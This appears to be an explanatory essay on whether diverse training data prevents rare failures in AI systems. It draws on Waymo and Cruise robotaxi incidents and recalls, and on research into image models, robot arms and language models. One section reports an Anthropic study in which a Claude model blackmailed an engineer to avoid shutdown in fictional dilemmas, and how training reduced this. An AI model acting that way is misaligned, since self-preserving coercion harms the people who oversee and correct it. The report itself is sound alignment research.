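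By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on November 5, three of them drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows the traffic behind it. The car went briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The June software had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only where a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

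California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesman called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents followed earlier corrective actions. Waymo called the incidents "largely isolated". It has kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the system reliably handles construction zones and emergency vehicles before driverless trips resume.

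Waymo then filed another recall, of 4,488 vehicles, which appears to cover its entire fleet. The company said the defect arises in "unusual circumstances" (quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events. At the end of November it was still working on a final remedy, and for now it keeps the cars off freeways.

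Waymo filed a second recall at the same time because its cars had failed to stay stopped at junctions when police officers directing traffic by hand signalled them to. It had updated the software before filing, but it's too early to tell whether the fix will hold.

### Would more cities have helped?

Phoenix and San Francisco are Waymo's oldest public markets and the two where it has driven the most, so unfamiliarity with the city can't be the main cause. They appear in the record partly because both have had freeway rides since Waymo introduced them, according to Police1, while most of its other cities have never had them. But the events show that years of driving in a city aren't enough to prevent this failure. Waymo's cars probably had less experience of driverless freeway driving, which they had been doing for only a few months.

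American cities all close freeway lanes, and they use much the same cones and signs. Closures therefore resemble the 800 common types in the invented example of cities A, B and C. Recordings from more cities would have added examples of closures, but a company learns as much about such common types from extra miles in a city it already knows. Waymo also hadn't overlooked construction, which is one of the eleven groups in the rare-scene dataset it published in 2025.

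More examples might still improve recognition, especially if engineers chose them for that purpose. They would probably do less to correct the software's wrong priorities, which depend on how it weighs two hazards it may already have detected.

Familiarity with a road could even make this failure more likely. The planners that Poh and colleagues tested did better on streets they had memorised, but a closure makes the memorised layout wrong. Nobody has shown that this happened to Waymo's cars. It would be worth testing in a simulator by closing lanes on roads that were in a planner's training data and on roads that weren't.

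Outsiders also can't tell whether the June software improved the cars. Waymo had 11 events in 40 days in the autumn, compared with 13 in the first six months of freeway service, but it may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn and hasn't published the mileage. All 13 spring events fell on three days, probably because cars running the same software are more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake at the same closure. The number of events therefore depends heavily on how many Waymo cars pass a confusing closure before someone notices, and the 13 events may amount to only three or four separate failures.

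### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be impossible to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The San Antonio car could already notice the flood without more pictures of floods, but it responded wrongly. Slowing down is sensible on most wet roads, because most standing water is shallow and stopping in a fast lane risks a collision from behind, but it is dangerous when the water is deep.

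Recordings of human drivers could in principle teach a model to respond better to floods. But the recordings usually don't show how deep the water was, and some people drive into floods and get through. A model that copied them would learn lucky decisions along with good ones. Engineers could instead write an explicit rule to stop, or train the model in simulated floods where they know the depth.

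Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its first remedy, which began on the day of the flood, used weather controls and map changes to restrict the cars' access to faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It didn't change how the cars respond to water. A final remedy was still under development on May 11, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

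San Francisco flooded on November 18. Water spouting from manhole covers covered two lanes of Oak Street, and a Waymo car stopped in front of it, blocking one of the few lanes still usable, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*. A second car was stuck at another junction. Waymo had monitored the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it suspended its Bay Area service at around 11 that morning, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*.

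The Oak Street car stopped, which is much safer than driving into deep water, but it failed to find the passable lane that the drivers around it could find. The case doesn't show whether Waymo has fixed the April defect, because that defect concerned faster roads.

Five days later Waymo paused its Bay Area rides again, this time before the storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Such pauses work well as a safety measure, but if Waymo's record in wet weather improves, part of the improvement will come from using forecasts to keep its cars off the road during storms.

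### Stopped school buses

American traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the event and the investigation, which the agency opened in October in response to a media report.

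Waymo traced the fault to a software release from August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way while the stop arm was still out.

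This is the most direct evidence against the fifth premise. In the simulations by Baniodeh and colleagues, failures fell as predictions of road users' movements improved. With the school buses, a change to the prediction method caused a failure that the cars hadn't shown before. Waymo hasn't said whether the new method was more accurate on average. But a company would be unlikely to install a method across its fleet if it did worse on the company's own tests, so average error probably fell or stayed level while behaviour around school buses got worse.

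A lack of examples was not the problem either, since school buses stop on ordinary streets every weekday of term and the cars had usually stopped for them correctly before the release. Data from ten more cities would have included more school buses, but the cars would still have had two rules that could conflict.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The new software no longer prioritized moving out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all from between September 25 and November 14, but no collisions.

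By then the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend its service because it believed the new software was enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

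It did not end the violations. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, describes one from January 12, 2026. A bus had stopped on a five-lane Austin street to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

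The car's first response had been right, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. More training data might have helped only by making the software confident enough to decide without human help. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, so it did no worse than most of the traffic around it. But those drivers made separate decisions, while a fault in Waymo's software or procedures could repeat at every bus stop in every city it serves.

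In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" to examine whether Waymo's 2025 fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the total is confidential. If NHTSA included the 12 citations that Waymo had linked to the August software, at least 13 incidents must have happened after the fix to make up a majority.

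A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't necessarily mean that it failed, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before Waymo removed it, and NHTSA then had almost a year to collect later incidents. If there had been, hypothetically, 15 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by 73%. Austin's own count rose only from 19 in late November to 20 in Campus Safety's January 6 report, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), although the later figure may have been a few weeks old and the period included the winter holidays. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. NHTSA's query is only a step in an investigation, and the agency hasn't found that the fix was inadequate.

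The January case suggests another possibility, that the November software fixed the fault it was written for and the cars kept passing school buses for other reasons. If so, there were at least two problems, which a count of violations would not distinguish, and fixing the second would require better procedures for remote staff.

Austin has 19 documented violations and Atlanta has six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Something about Austin's streets might make the failure more common there, but a simpler explanation is that the city detects more of it. The bus in the January case had cameras that record any vehicle passing an extended stop arm. A district without such cameras might never learn that a robotaxi had passed one of its buses.

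### A power cut and a dragged pedestrian

The power failed in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, and a Reuters photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows a Waymo car stopped in the road.

Unlike a flooded underpass, a power cut can affect cars all over a city at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on a normal day 1% of a city's 1,000 robotaxis are stuck at any moment. Ten stalled cars scattered across the city are a nuisance. If a power cut strands 30% of the fleet for a day, 300 cars could block junctions, bus routes and fire engines at the same time. Yet one such day a year would raise the yearly average only from 1% to about 1.08%. An average over miles or days doesn't show whether failures happen together, so it reveals almost nothing about the risk of many cars failing at once.

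The best-known failure by another operator came on October 2, 2023, also in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise later lost its permits to run a driverless service and to test without a human driver, according to the California State Assembly.

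Hardly any dataset would contain that sequence of events, and a company could drive for decades without recording another. But as in Waymo's mistakes, the software applied a response that works in ordinary traffic to a situation that called for a different one. Pulling over after a minor collision is normally right, as are making way for a bus, keeping clear of other freeway hazards and slowing down for water. We would expect such mistakes in the tail if familiar rules combine there in unfamiliar ways, as in Koopman's example of the construction worker holding a stop sign.

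### Why failures are easier to see than fixes

Waymo's defenders reasonably argue that a bigger fleet will produce a longer list of incidents even if the cars are improving. Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in 2024. Its total passed 100 million in July 2025 and 271 million by the end of June 2026, an increase of roughly 170 million in about a year. A mistake that happens once every ten million miles would have occurred about four times in 2024 and about 17 times in that later year. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation, it inferred that other cases were likely because Waymo was driving about two million miles a week.

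Fixes that work also attract little attention. Waymo has issued recalls over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles and over its cars' behaviour around towed vehicles, according to Parks. One of these recalls, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles running software older than a November 2024 release, so Waymo had the replacement six months before it filed the report. These older faults have not led to anything like the dispute over freeways. That is some evidence that the fixes worked, but a count of later collisions with gates and poles would be stronger evidence. Researchers could look for such collisions in the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA.

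A company can also correct a mistake across its fleet faster than human drivers can learn from one. Waymo took 12 days to install its school bus fix in all of the roughly 3,000 affected cars. A driving school could not teach that many people a new habit in that time or make sure that they all kept it.

However, mistakes that don't cause a crash may go unnoticed, so the public record may be incomplete. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school on January 23, 2026, the company reported it to NHTSA (2026) the same day, but the school bus investigation began only because someone in Atlanta had filmed the car involved. Cars may have made mistakes around other closed lanes and stopped buses without anyone seeing, and they may also have handled a great many correctly.

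The number of attempts is missing. Three cars entering a closure would be alarming if only ten had approached it, and much less so if 10,000 had. Waymo presumably knows roughly how many closures, floods and stopped buses its cars have encountered. If it published failures per encounter for each software release, along with its models' error on recordings of the same situations, outsiders could test the fifth premise directly by checking whether failures on the road fell after the models' error did.

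### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the failures by where they can happen, which part of the system went wrong, and their status at the start of December 2026. Some causes are uncertain because Waymo's reports are brief and several investigations are still open.

| Failure | Local or found everywhere | Main fault | Fixed or recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing ramp closure signs, Phoenix | Everywhere with freeways | Recognition, and operations, because the closures were planned | Cars entered closed lanes again after two rounds of fixes |
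| Entering coned-off lanes, Bay Area | Everywhere with freeways | Recognition, decision or both | Recurring, with no final remedy |
| Trying to pass a police traffic break | Everywhere with freeways | Unclear | Freeway rides paused |
| Ignoring police hand signals | Everywhere | Unclear | New software installed, too early to judge |
| Driving into floodwater, San Antonio | More common in some cities | Decision | Limited by weather and map restrictions |
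| Blocking a passable lane in a flood, San Francisco | More common in some cities | Decision | Service paused during storms |
| Passing school buses, autumn 2025 | Everywhere in the United States | Decision, after a change to prediction | That fault probably fixed, though violations continued |
| Passing a school bus, January 2026 | Everywhere in the United States | Operations, because a remote agent gave a wrong answer | Under investigation, with no citations since March according to Waymo |
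| Stalling in a power cut | Everywhere | Operations, at least in part | No comparable event known since |
| Cruise's dragging of a pedestrian | Everywhere | Recognition, then decision | Cruise lost its permits |

None of the failures in the table clearly resulted from a car meeting something that exists only in one city. Flooding comes closest to a local problem, but the car had detected the water. Driving in more cities would therefore have been an indirect way to prevent these failures, mainly by adding more closures, floods and school buses to the recordings.

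Recognition failed in some of the construction-zone events and in the Cruise case, and more relevant examples could plausibly have helped. Where the car made the wrong decision, the company would need examples of the correct response or a change to the rules. Neither more examples nor new rules would have corrected the mistake made by the agent in Michigan.

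## Whether the same pattern holds in other AI systems

Varied data has helped driving models more clearly in new places than in rare situations. Researchers have studied similar questions in image recognition, robot arms and language models. If the same pattern appears there, the cause is probably general to machine learning, but if it doesn't, the cause may be specific to driving.

### Effective robustness in image recognition

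A ratio of errors in two cities can flatter a planner that drives badly at home. Researchers who study image recognition have a measure that avoids this problem. They take many ordinary models and plot each one's accuracy on a standard test against its accuracy on a shifted test, such as drawings of the same objects. They then fit a curve, β, that predicts the second accuracy from the first. Effective robustness is how far a new model scores above that prediction:

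effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Researchers usually use ImageNet's test set as the standard test. Models trained on ImageNet typically lose 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in almost the same way. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, loses only 6. If CLIP scored 75% on ImageNet, it would score 69% on ImageNetV2. A model trained on ImageNet with the same starting score would be expected to get 63%, so CLIP's effective robustness would be 6 points.

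CLIP's advantage could have come from the number of training images, their variety, the captions, the text prompts at test time or the loss function. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) separated these causes. Earlier work had ruled out size alone by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy on both tests but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test the captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. A model trained on the pictures with this text was about as robust as one trained on the same pictures with category labels.

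The next experiment used 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. A model trained on the pictures without their captions, but with category labels for about 11% of them, averaged 18.8% accuracy on the shifted tests. A CLIP model also trained on all the captions averaged 19.9%. Prompts and loss functions made little difference either, which left the variety of the training images as the main cause.

This is good evidence that diversity matters more than volume, but it doesn't show how variety helps. Varied photographs might teach a model features that also work on drawings, or the web images might include a lot of drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested these explanations by training a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and similar images. The team applied it to about 200 million web images, then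 trained CLIP models on different mixtures of 57 million images each.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images, roughly 8–14% drawings and paintings | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by drawings and paintings | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Most of CLIP's success with drawings therefore came from having trained on drawings. On most of the drawing tests, models trained only on photographs stayed at around 40% of the accuracy that equally large random samples gave, whether they trained on 4 million images or 57 million. Driving results can likewise be mistaken for generalization when a model trains on many cities and one of them is the test city.

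Still, 17.8% is far better than guessing, so the models learned something about drawings from photographs. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy. Combining broad data with a little data from the new domain worked well, much as adding a few minutes of labelled Singapore driving helped the RoCA planner trained in Boston.

### Objects that seldom appear online

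A drawing of a dog is a new version of something common, so it resembles a new city more than a rare situation. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a test of the long tail. It compares how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training datasets with the performance of 34 models that recognise or generate images.

Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples of a concept raised performance on that concept by about the same number of points. In a hypothetical case where the gain was 10 points, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% would require 1,000 times as many examples. The pattern remained after Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

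Concepts that were rare in one dataset also tended to be rare in the others, even though the datasets ranged from 3 million to 400 million images and their makers had filtered them differently. A larger web dataset therefore contains more of everything in roughly the same proportions. Similarly, floods and loose horses would probably be about as rare in driving data from another ordinary city.

Udandarao and colleagues tested the long tail directly by collecting pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on these than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since a wormsnake is also hard to tell from other small snakes. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as models improved.

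A company can also narrow the gap between common and rare concepts by showing a model its rare examples more often. In *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), a model trained this way beat a comparison model on rare concepts after seeing half as many samples, and did almost as well on common ones. This agrees with the results of targeted data in driving. But repeating examples can't help with a concept that the dataset lacks.

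Models can sometimes handle rare combinations of common things. People seldom write "yellow banana" in a caption, because bananas are usually yellow, yet models handle the combination well. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) explains that a colour looks much the same on any object, so a model can learn it from other objects. A word such as "before" is harder, because a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam. This kind of reasoning about time also appears in only about 0.2% of the data, and collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't change what people leave out.

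The same distinction may explain why some unfamiliar driving situations are easier than others. The planner that Zheng and colleagues tested could edge past an obstacle on a highway by combining two skills that work much the same way everywhere. Koopman's example of a construction worker with a hand on the pole of a stop sign is harder, because the worker's hand changes what drivers must do at the sign.

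### Household objects around the world

Image recognition also has a geographic gap, similar to the one self-driving cars show between cities. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone* (de Vries, 2019) found that commercial services were about 15–20% more accurate on household items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. The pictures came from Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at many income levels. On a later dataset, *GeoDE* (2023), CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but only 67% in East Asia.

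Better models did not remove the gap at first. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* They found that, as ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on Dollar Street improved almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa. The gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. That comparison overstates the problem, because a model that recognises hardly anything can't have a large gap. But the best CLIP model also had a gap of 17.0 points, compared with an average of 14.5 points for an older family of networks.

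Since then, far more data has helped only a little. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models at Google DeepMind on 1, 10 and 100 billion different images. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so those with smaller datasets saw the same images repeatedly. The table shows results for the largest model.

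| Different training images | Error on Dollar Street | Gap between income groups | Gap between regions on GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50.0% | 32.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 billion | 48.6% | 33.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 billion | 47.4% | 32.1 points | 2.7 points |

A hundred times as many images reduced error on Dollar Street by only 2.6 points, and the fitted curves level off at about 44% error. Scale reduced disparities between regions on GeoDE, but the income gap hardly changed for this model and rose slightly for the medium-sized one, so these results only partly support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that scale reduces disparities. Scale helped much more with guessing where a Dollar Street photograph came from, reducing error from 64.6% to 53.7%, but a model can guess the location without recognising the objects in the photograph.

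Filtering images could also undo some of the benefit of variety. When Wang and colleagues kept only images that closely matched their captions, a common way to improve data quality, performance rose on mostly Western tests and fell on culturally diverse ones. Leaving night driving out of nuPlan to get cleaner labels carried a similar risk.

The income gap has not closed, though *SigLIP 2* (2025), a newer image model from Google, reduced it slightly. *STAMP* (September 2026) reported that better models still gain more accuracy on pictures from richer homes than on those from poorer ones. The problem also extends beyond household objects. *BELDE* (2026) found that every type of model it tested for mapping land cover from above lost accuracy in new regions.

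Some of the income gap comes from the labels. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, relabelled Dollar Street by what each object is for, which reduced CLIP's gap between high and low incomes by a median of 6 points. An earlier version, *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025), cites a straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed". A model that correctly labels it a mat is marked wrong. Similarly, some safe human drivers lost points under nuPlan's rules in German cities.

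Most of these objects, unlike floods, are common where people use them and rare only in the training data, so local pictures should help. In early experiments, Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model on more representative pictures, and the gap between regions shrank by more than two-thirds.

### Robot arms in new rooms

One of the cleanest comparisons of data diversity and data volume comes from robot manipulation. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues taught a robot arm to imitate people pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad. They collected demonstrations in 32 environments, with a different bottle or mouse in each, and trained models on different subsets of the data. They tested the robot in eight new environments with objects it had not handled before.

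Each model received a score from 0 to 1, and its distance from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law as the number of environments and objects grew. More environments also helped when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Extra demonstrations in the same environments stopped helping at about 50 per environment-object pair. With 32 pairs, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time on these tasks and on two others, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people could collect the data for the two extra tasks in an afternoon.

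The sidewalk robots that Suomela and colleagues tested improved more slowly, and halving their failure rate would take about 21 times as many locations. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues reached a score of 0.933 with 32 pairs and predict that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191, which is about four times as many pairs for each halving of the gap to a perfect score. However, they had only six data points, so they fitted a curve with no error floor. NVIDIA's early driving curve also had no floor, and it proved too optimistic.

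Varied demonstrations alone weren't enough. The water-pouring robot scored 0.90 when its vision network was first trained on a large collection of general images, and 0.03 when the network was trained from scratch. Lin and colleagues also found that error on recorded actions often failed to predict how well the robot performed, a weakness it shares with displacement error in driving.

These results support the second premise, that data from more places removes the loss in new ones. They provide little evidence about the fourth, because a new mug on a new table is an ordinary situation, and a robot can succeed nine times in ten without handling anything rare.

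### Rare words in small language models

*LongTail-Swap* (2025) tests language models on words that appeared only a few times in their training data. One of its tasks pairs a sentence that uses a rare word sensibly with one that doesn't, and checks which one the model assigns the higher probability. The models had trained on only 10 million or 100 million words, so the researchers could count how often each word appeared.

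When researchers put a training sentence containing the rare word in front of the test sentence, almost all the models did better on words that had appeared fewer than eight times. The models had already trained on that sentence but evidently hadn't learned all they could from it. This fits Liu and Feng's argument that having rare examples in the data doesn't guarantee that a model learns from them. The same method made the models worse on more common words, so it isn't a general remedy. The models were also tiny by current standards, and today's leading models may learn much more from a few examples.

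### Teaching a language model why

Anthropic's work on its Claude models is a more recent test, though it concerns behaviour more than knowledge. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by acting unethically, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, but in the dilemmas the model could use software tools to take actions. The researchers concluded that this gap in the training was largely responsible for the unethical behaviour.

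Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of extra material and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests.

| Extra training material | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of that material | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
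| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training an AI model on cases like those in a test fixed its behaviour on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Another training set consisted of conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. Although these conversations were much less like the test, training on them worked as well on it with one twenty-eighth of the material, and the resulting model had the best overall result in the audit. In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

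Broad material wasn't enough if its quality was poor. As one step in writing the advice conversations, Claude revised each answer to fit its principles more closely. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. The tests cover only certain kinds of misbehaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues say good results don't guarantee safety elsewhere.

Targeted driving data may have the same limit, since Zheng and colleagues published errors only for the types of situation they had added. A company that adds construction scenes until its construction score improves could learn from Anthropic's experience by checking other unusual situations separately.

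The comparison breaks down because the two tests have different purposes. Researchers care about the blackmail test mainly because it indicates how a model will behave in many other situations. A closed freeway lane, however, is dangerous in itself, so a fix that works only for closed lanes is still worth having. Kutasov and colleagues make a similar exception for narrow problems, such as a specific trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

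Claude had also read a lot about ethics before this training began, so training on a few million tokens could build on what it already knew. A planner trained only on driving has no such knowledge about water or road workers. Planners built on language models do, and Rowe and colleagues found that written explanations in their training data helped them too. But written explanations can't enable a camera to measure how deep the water is.

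Examples are also easier to generate for language models than for self-driving cars. Anthropic can generate tens of thousands of dilemmas as text, but a generated flood is useful for driving only if it looks and behaves like a real one.

### How far the driving evidence carries over

The driving evidence might apply to other AI systems partly because rarity can be measured the same way in any dataset. The calculation of how many kinds of situation a dataset misses uses only their frequencies, so it works as well for words or molecules as for events on the road. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the size of models. If the number of concepts a model can learn grows with its size, and concept frequencies fall steeply enough with rank, the rarest of those concepts become scarce faster than the model grows, so its training data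 must also grow faster than the model. The paper places ordinary language close to the borderline, where data and model grow at the same rate.

Errors can also compound in any system that acts many times in a row. If an AI agent makes a mistake on one step in 1,000, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one during a task of 1,000 steps. A software agent can often run a test and undo its mistake, while a car can't undo a collision. Language models choose from a fixed list of tokens, so the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues about continuous actions doesn't apply to them directly. Training by trial and error should help agents recover from mistakes, as it helped driving models.

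Averages also hide poor performance on hard cases in other AI systems. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) tested how well models identify products in photographs taken by blind people. A GPT model recognised 98.5% of products in good photographs and 74.9% in poor ones. If 5% of the photographs were poor, its average would still be 97.3%. Molmo, an open model, trailed GPT by 12 points on good photographs and by 39 on poor ones. A test that used mostly good photographs would therefore badly understate the difference between the two models.

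One reason to doubt the comparison is that many of the driving models were small and trained only on driving. Even Waymo's largest research model had far fewer parameters than a leading language model. A model that has learned from much of the internet may handle more unfamiliar situations correctly. The gap on rare concepts narrows in larger CLIP models, which supports this. Driving planners built on large pretrained models provide a partial test. Alpamayo 2, the best of those that Wagner and colleagues tested, scored only about 5 out of 10 on uncommon scenarios. Its score may reflect difficulty turning knowledge into a path as much as gaps in the knowledge itself.

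A car also has very little time to decide what to do. Waymo's research model planned ten times a second, whereas a language model can often spend minutes on a problem, look something up or ask the user. Extra time is most useful when a system detects a problem, and a model that misinterprets an unusual request with high confidence may not use it.

The biggest difference is probably how often a system is allowed to fail. Lin's robot arm failed about once in ten attempts. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, or about 60,000 hours of driving at 25 miles per hour. A system can ignore almost everything in the long tail if it is allowed to fail one time in ten, but not if it must run for years without a serious mistake. Driving may therefore look unusually hard because its standard is so strict, and an AI tutor or a towel-folding robot might be good enough long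 before it can handle rare situations.

But this objection depends on what a system does, and people can give a language model work with equally strict standards. Rare failures also add up when a system is widely used. For example, a hypothetical model that failed dangerously once in a million uses would fail 1,000 times a day if people used it a billion times a day. The driving evidence is most relevant to AI systems whose rare mistakes do serious harm and are hard to reverse.

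Three conclusions hold despite these objections. A high average can't show that any system is safe in rare cases, because rare cases barely affect the average. Success in a new setting is evidence of generalisation only if someone has checked that the training data lacked that setting, as the experiment with drawings showed. Varied data also tends to help more than repetitive data when a system must handle new versions of ordinary situations, and the results for images and robots support this independently of driving.

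The inference that rare situations need their own data holds only in a weaker form outside driving. It fits the image models fairly well, but the advice conversations improved Claude's behaviour in dilemmas they didn't resemble. Researchers could test it in a large language model by removing one rare subject from the training data, keeping everything related to it, and measuring what the model can still do. The exponents and error floors from driving don't apply to other systems, since they differed between planners even on the same roads.
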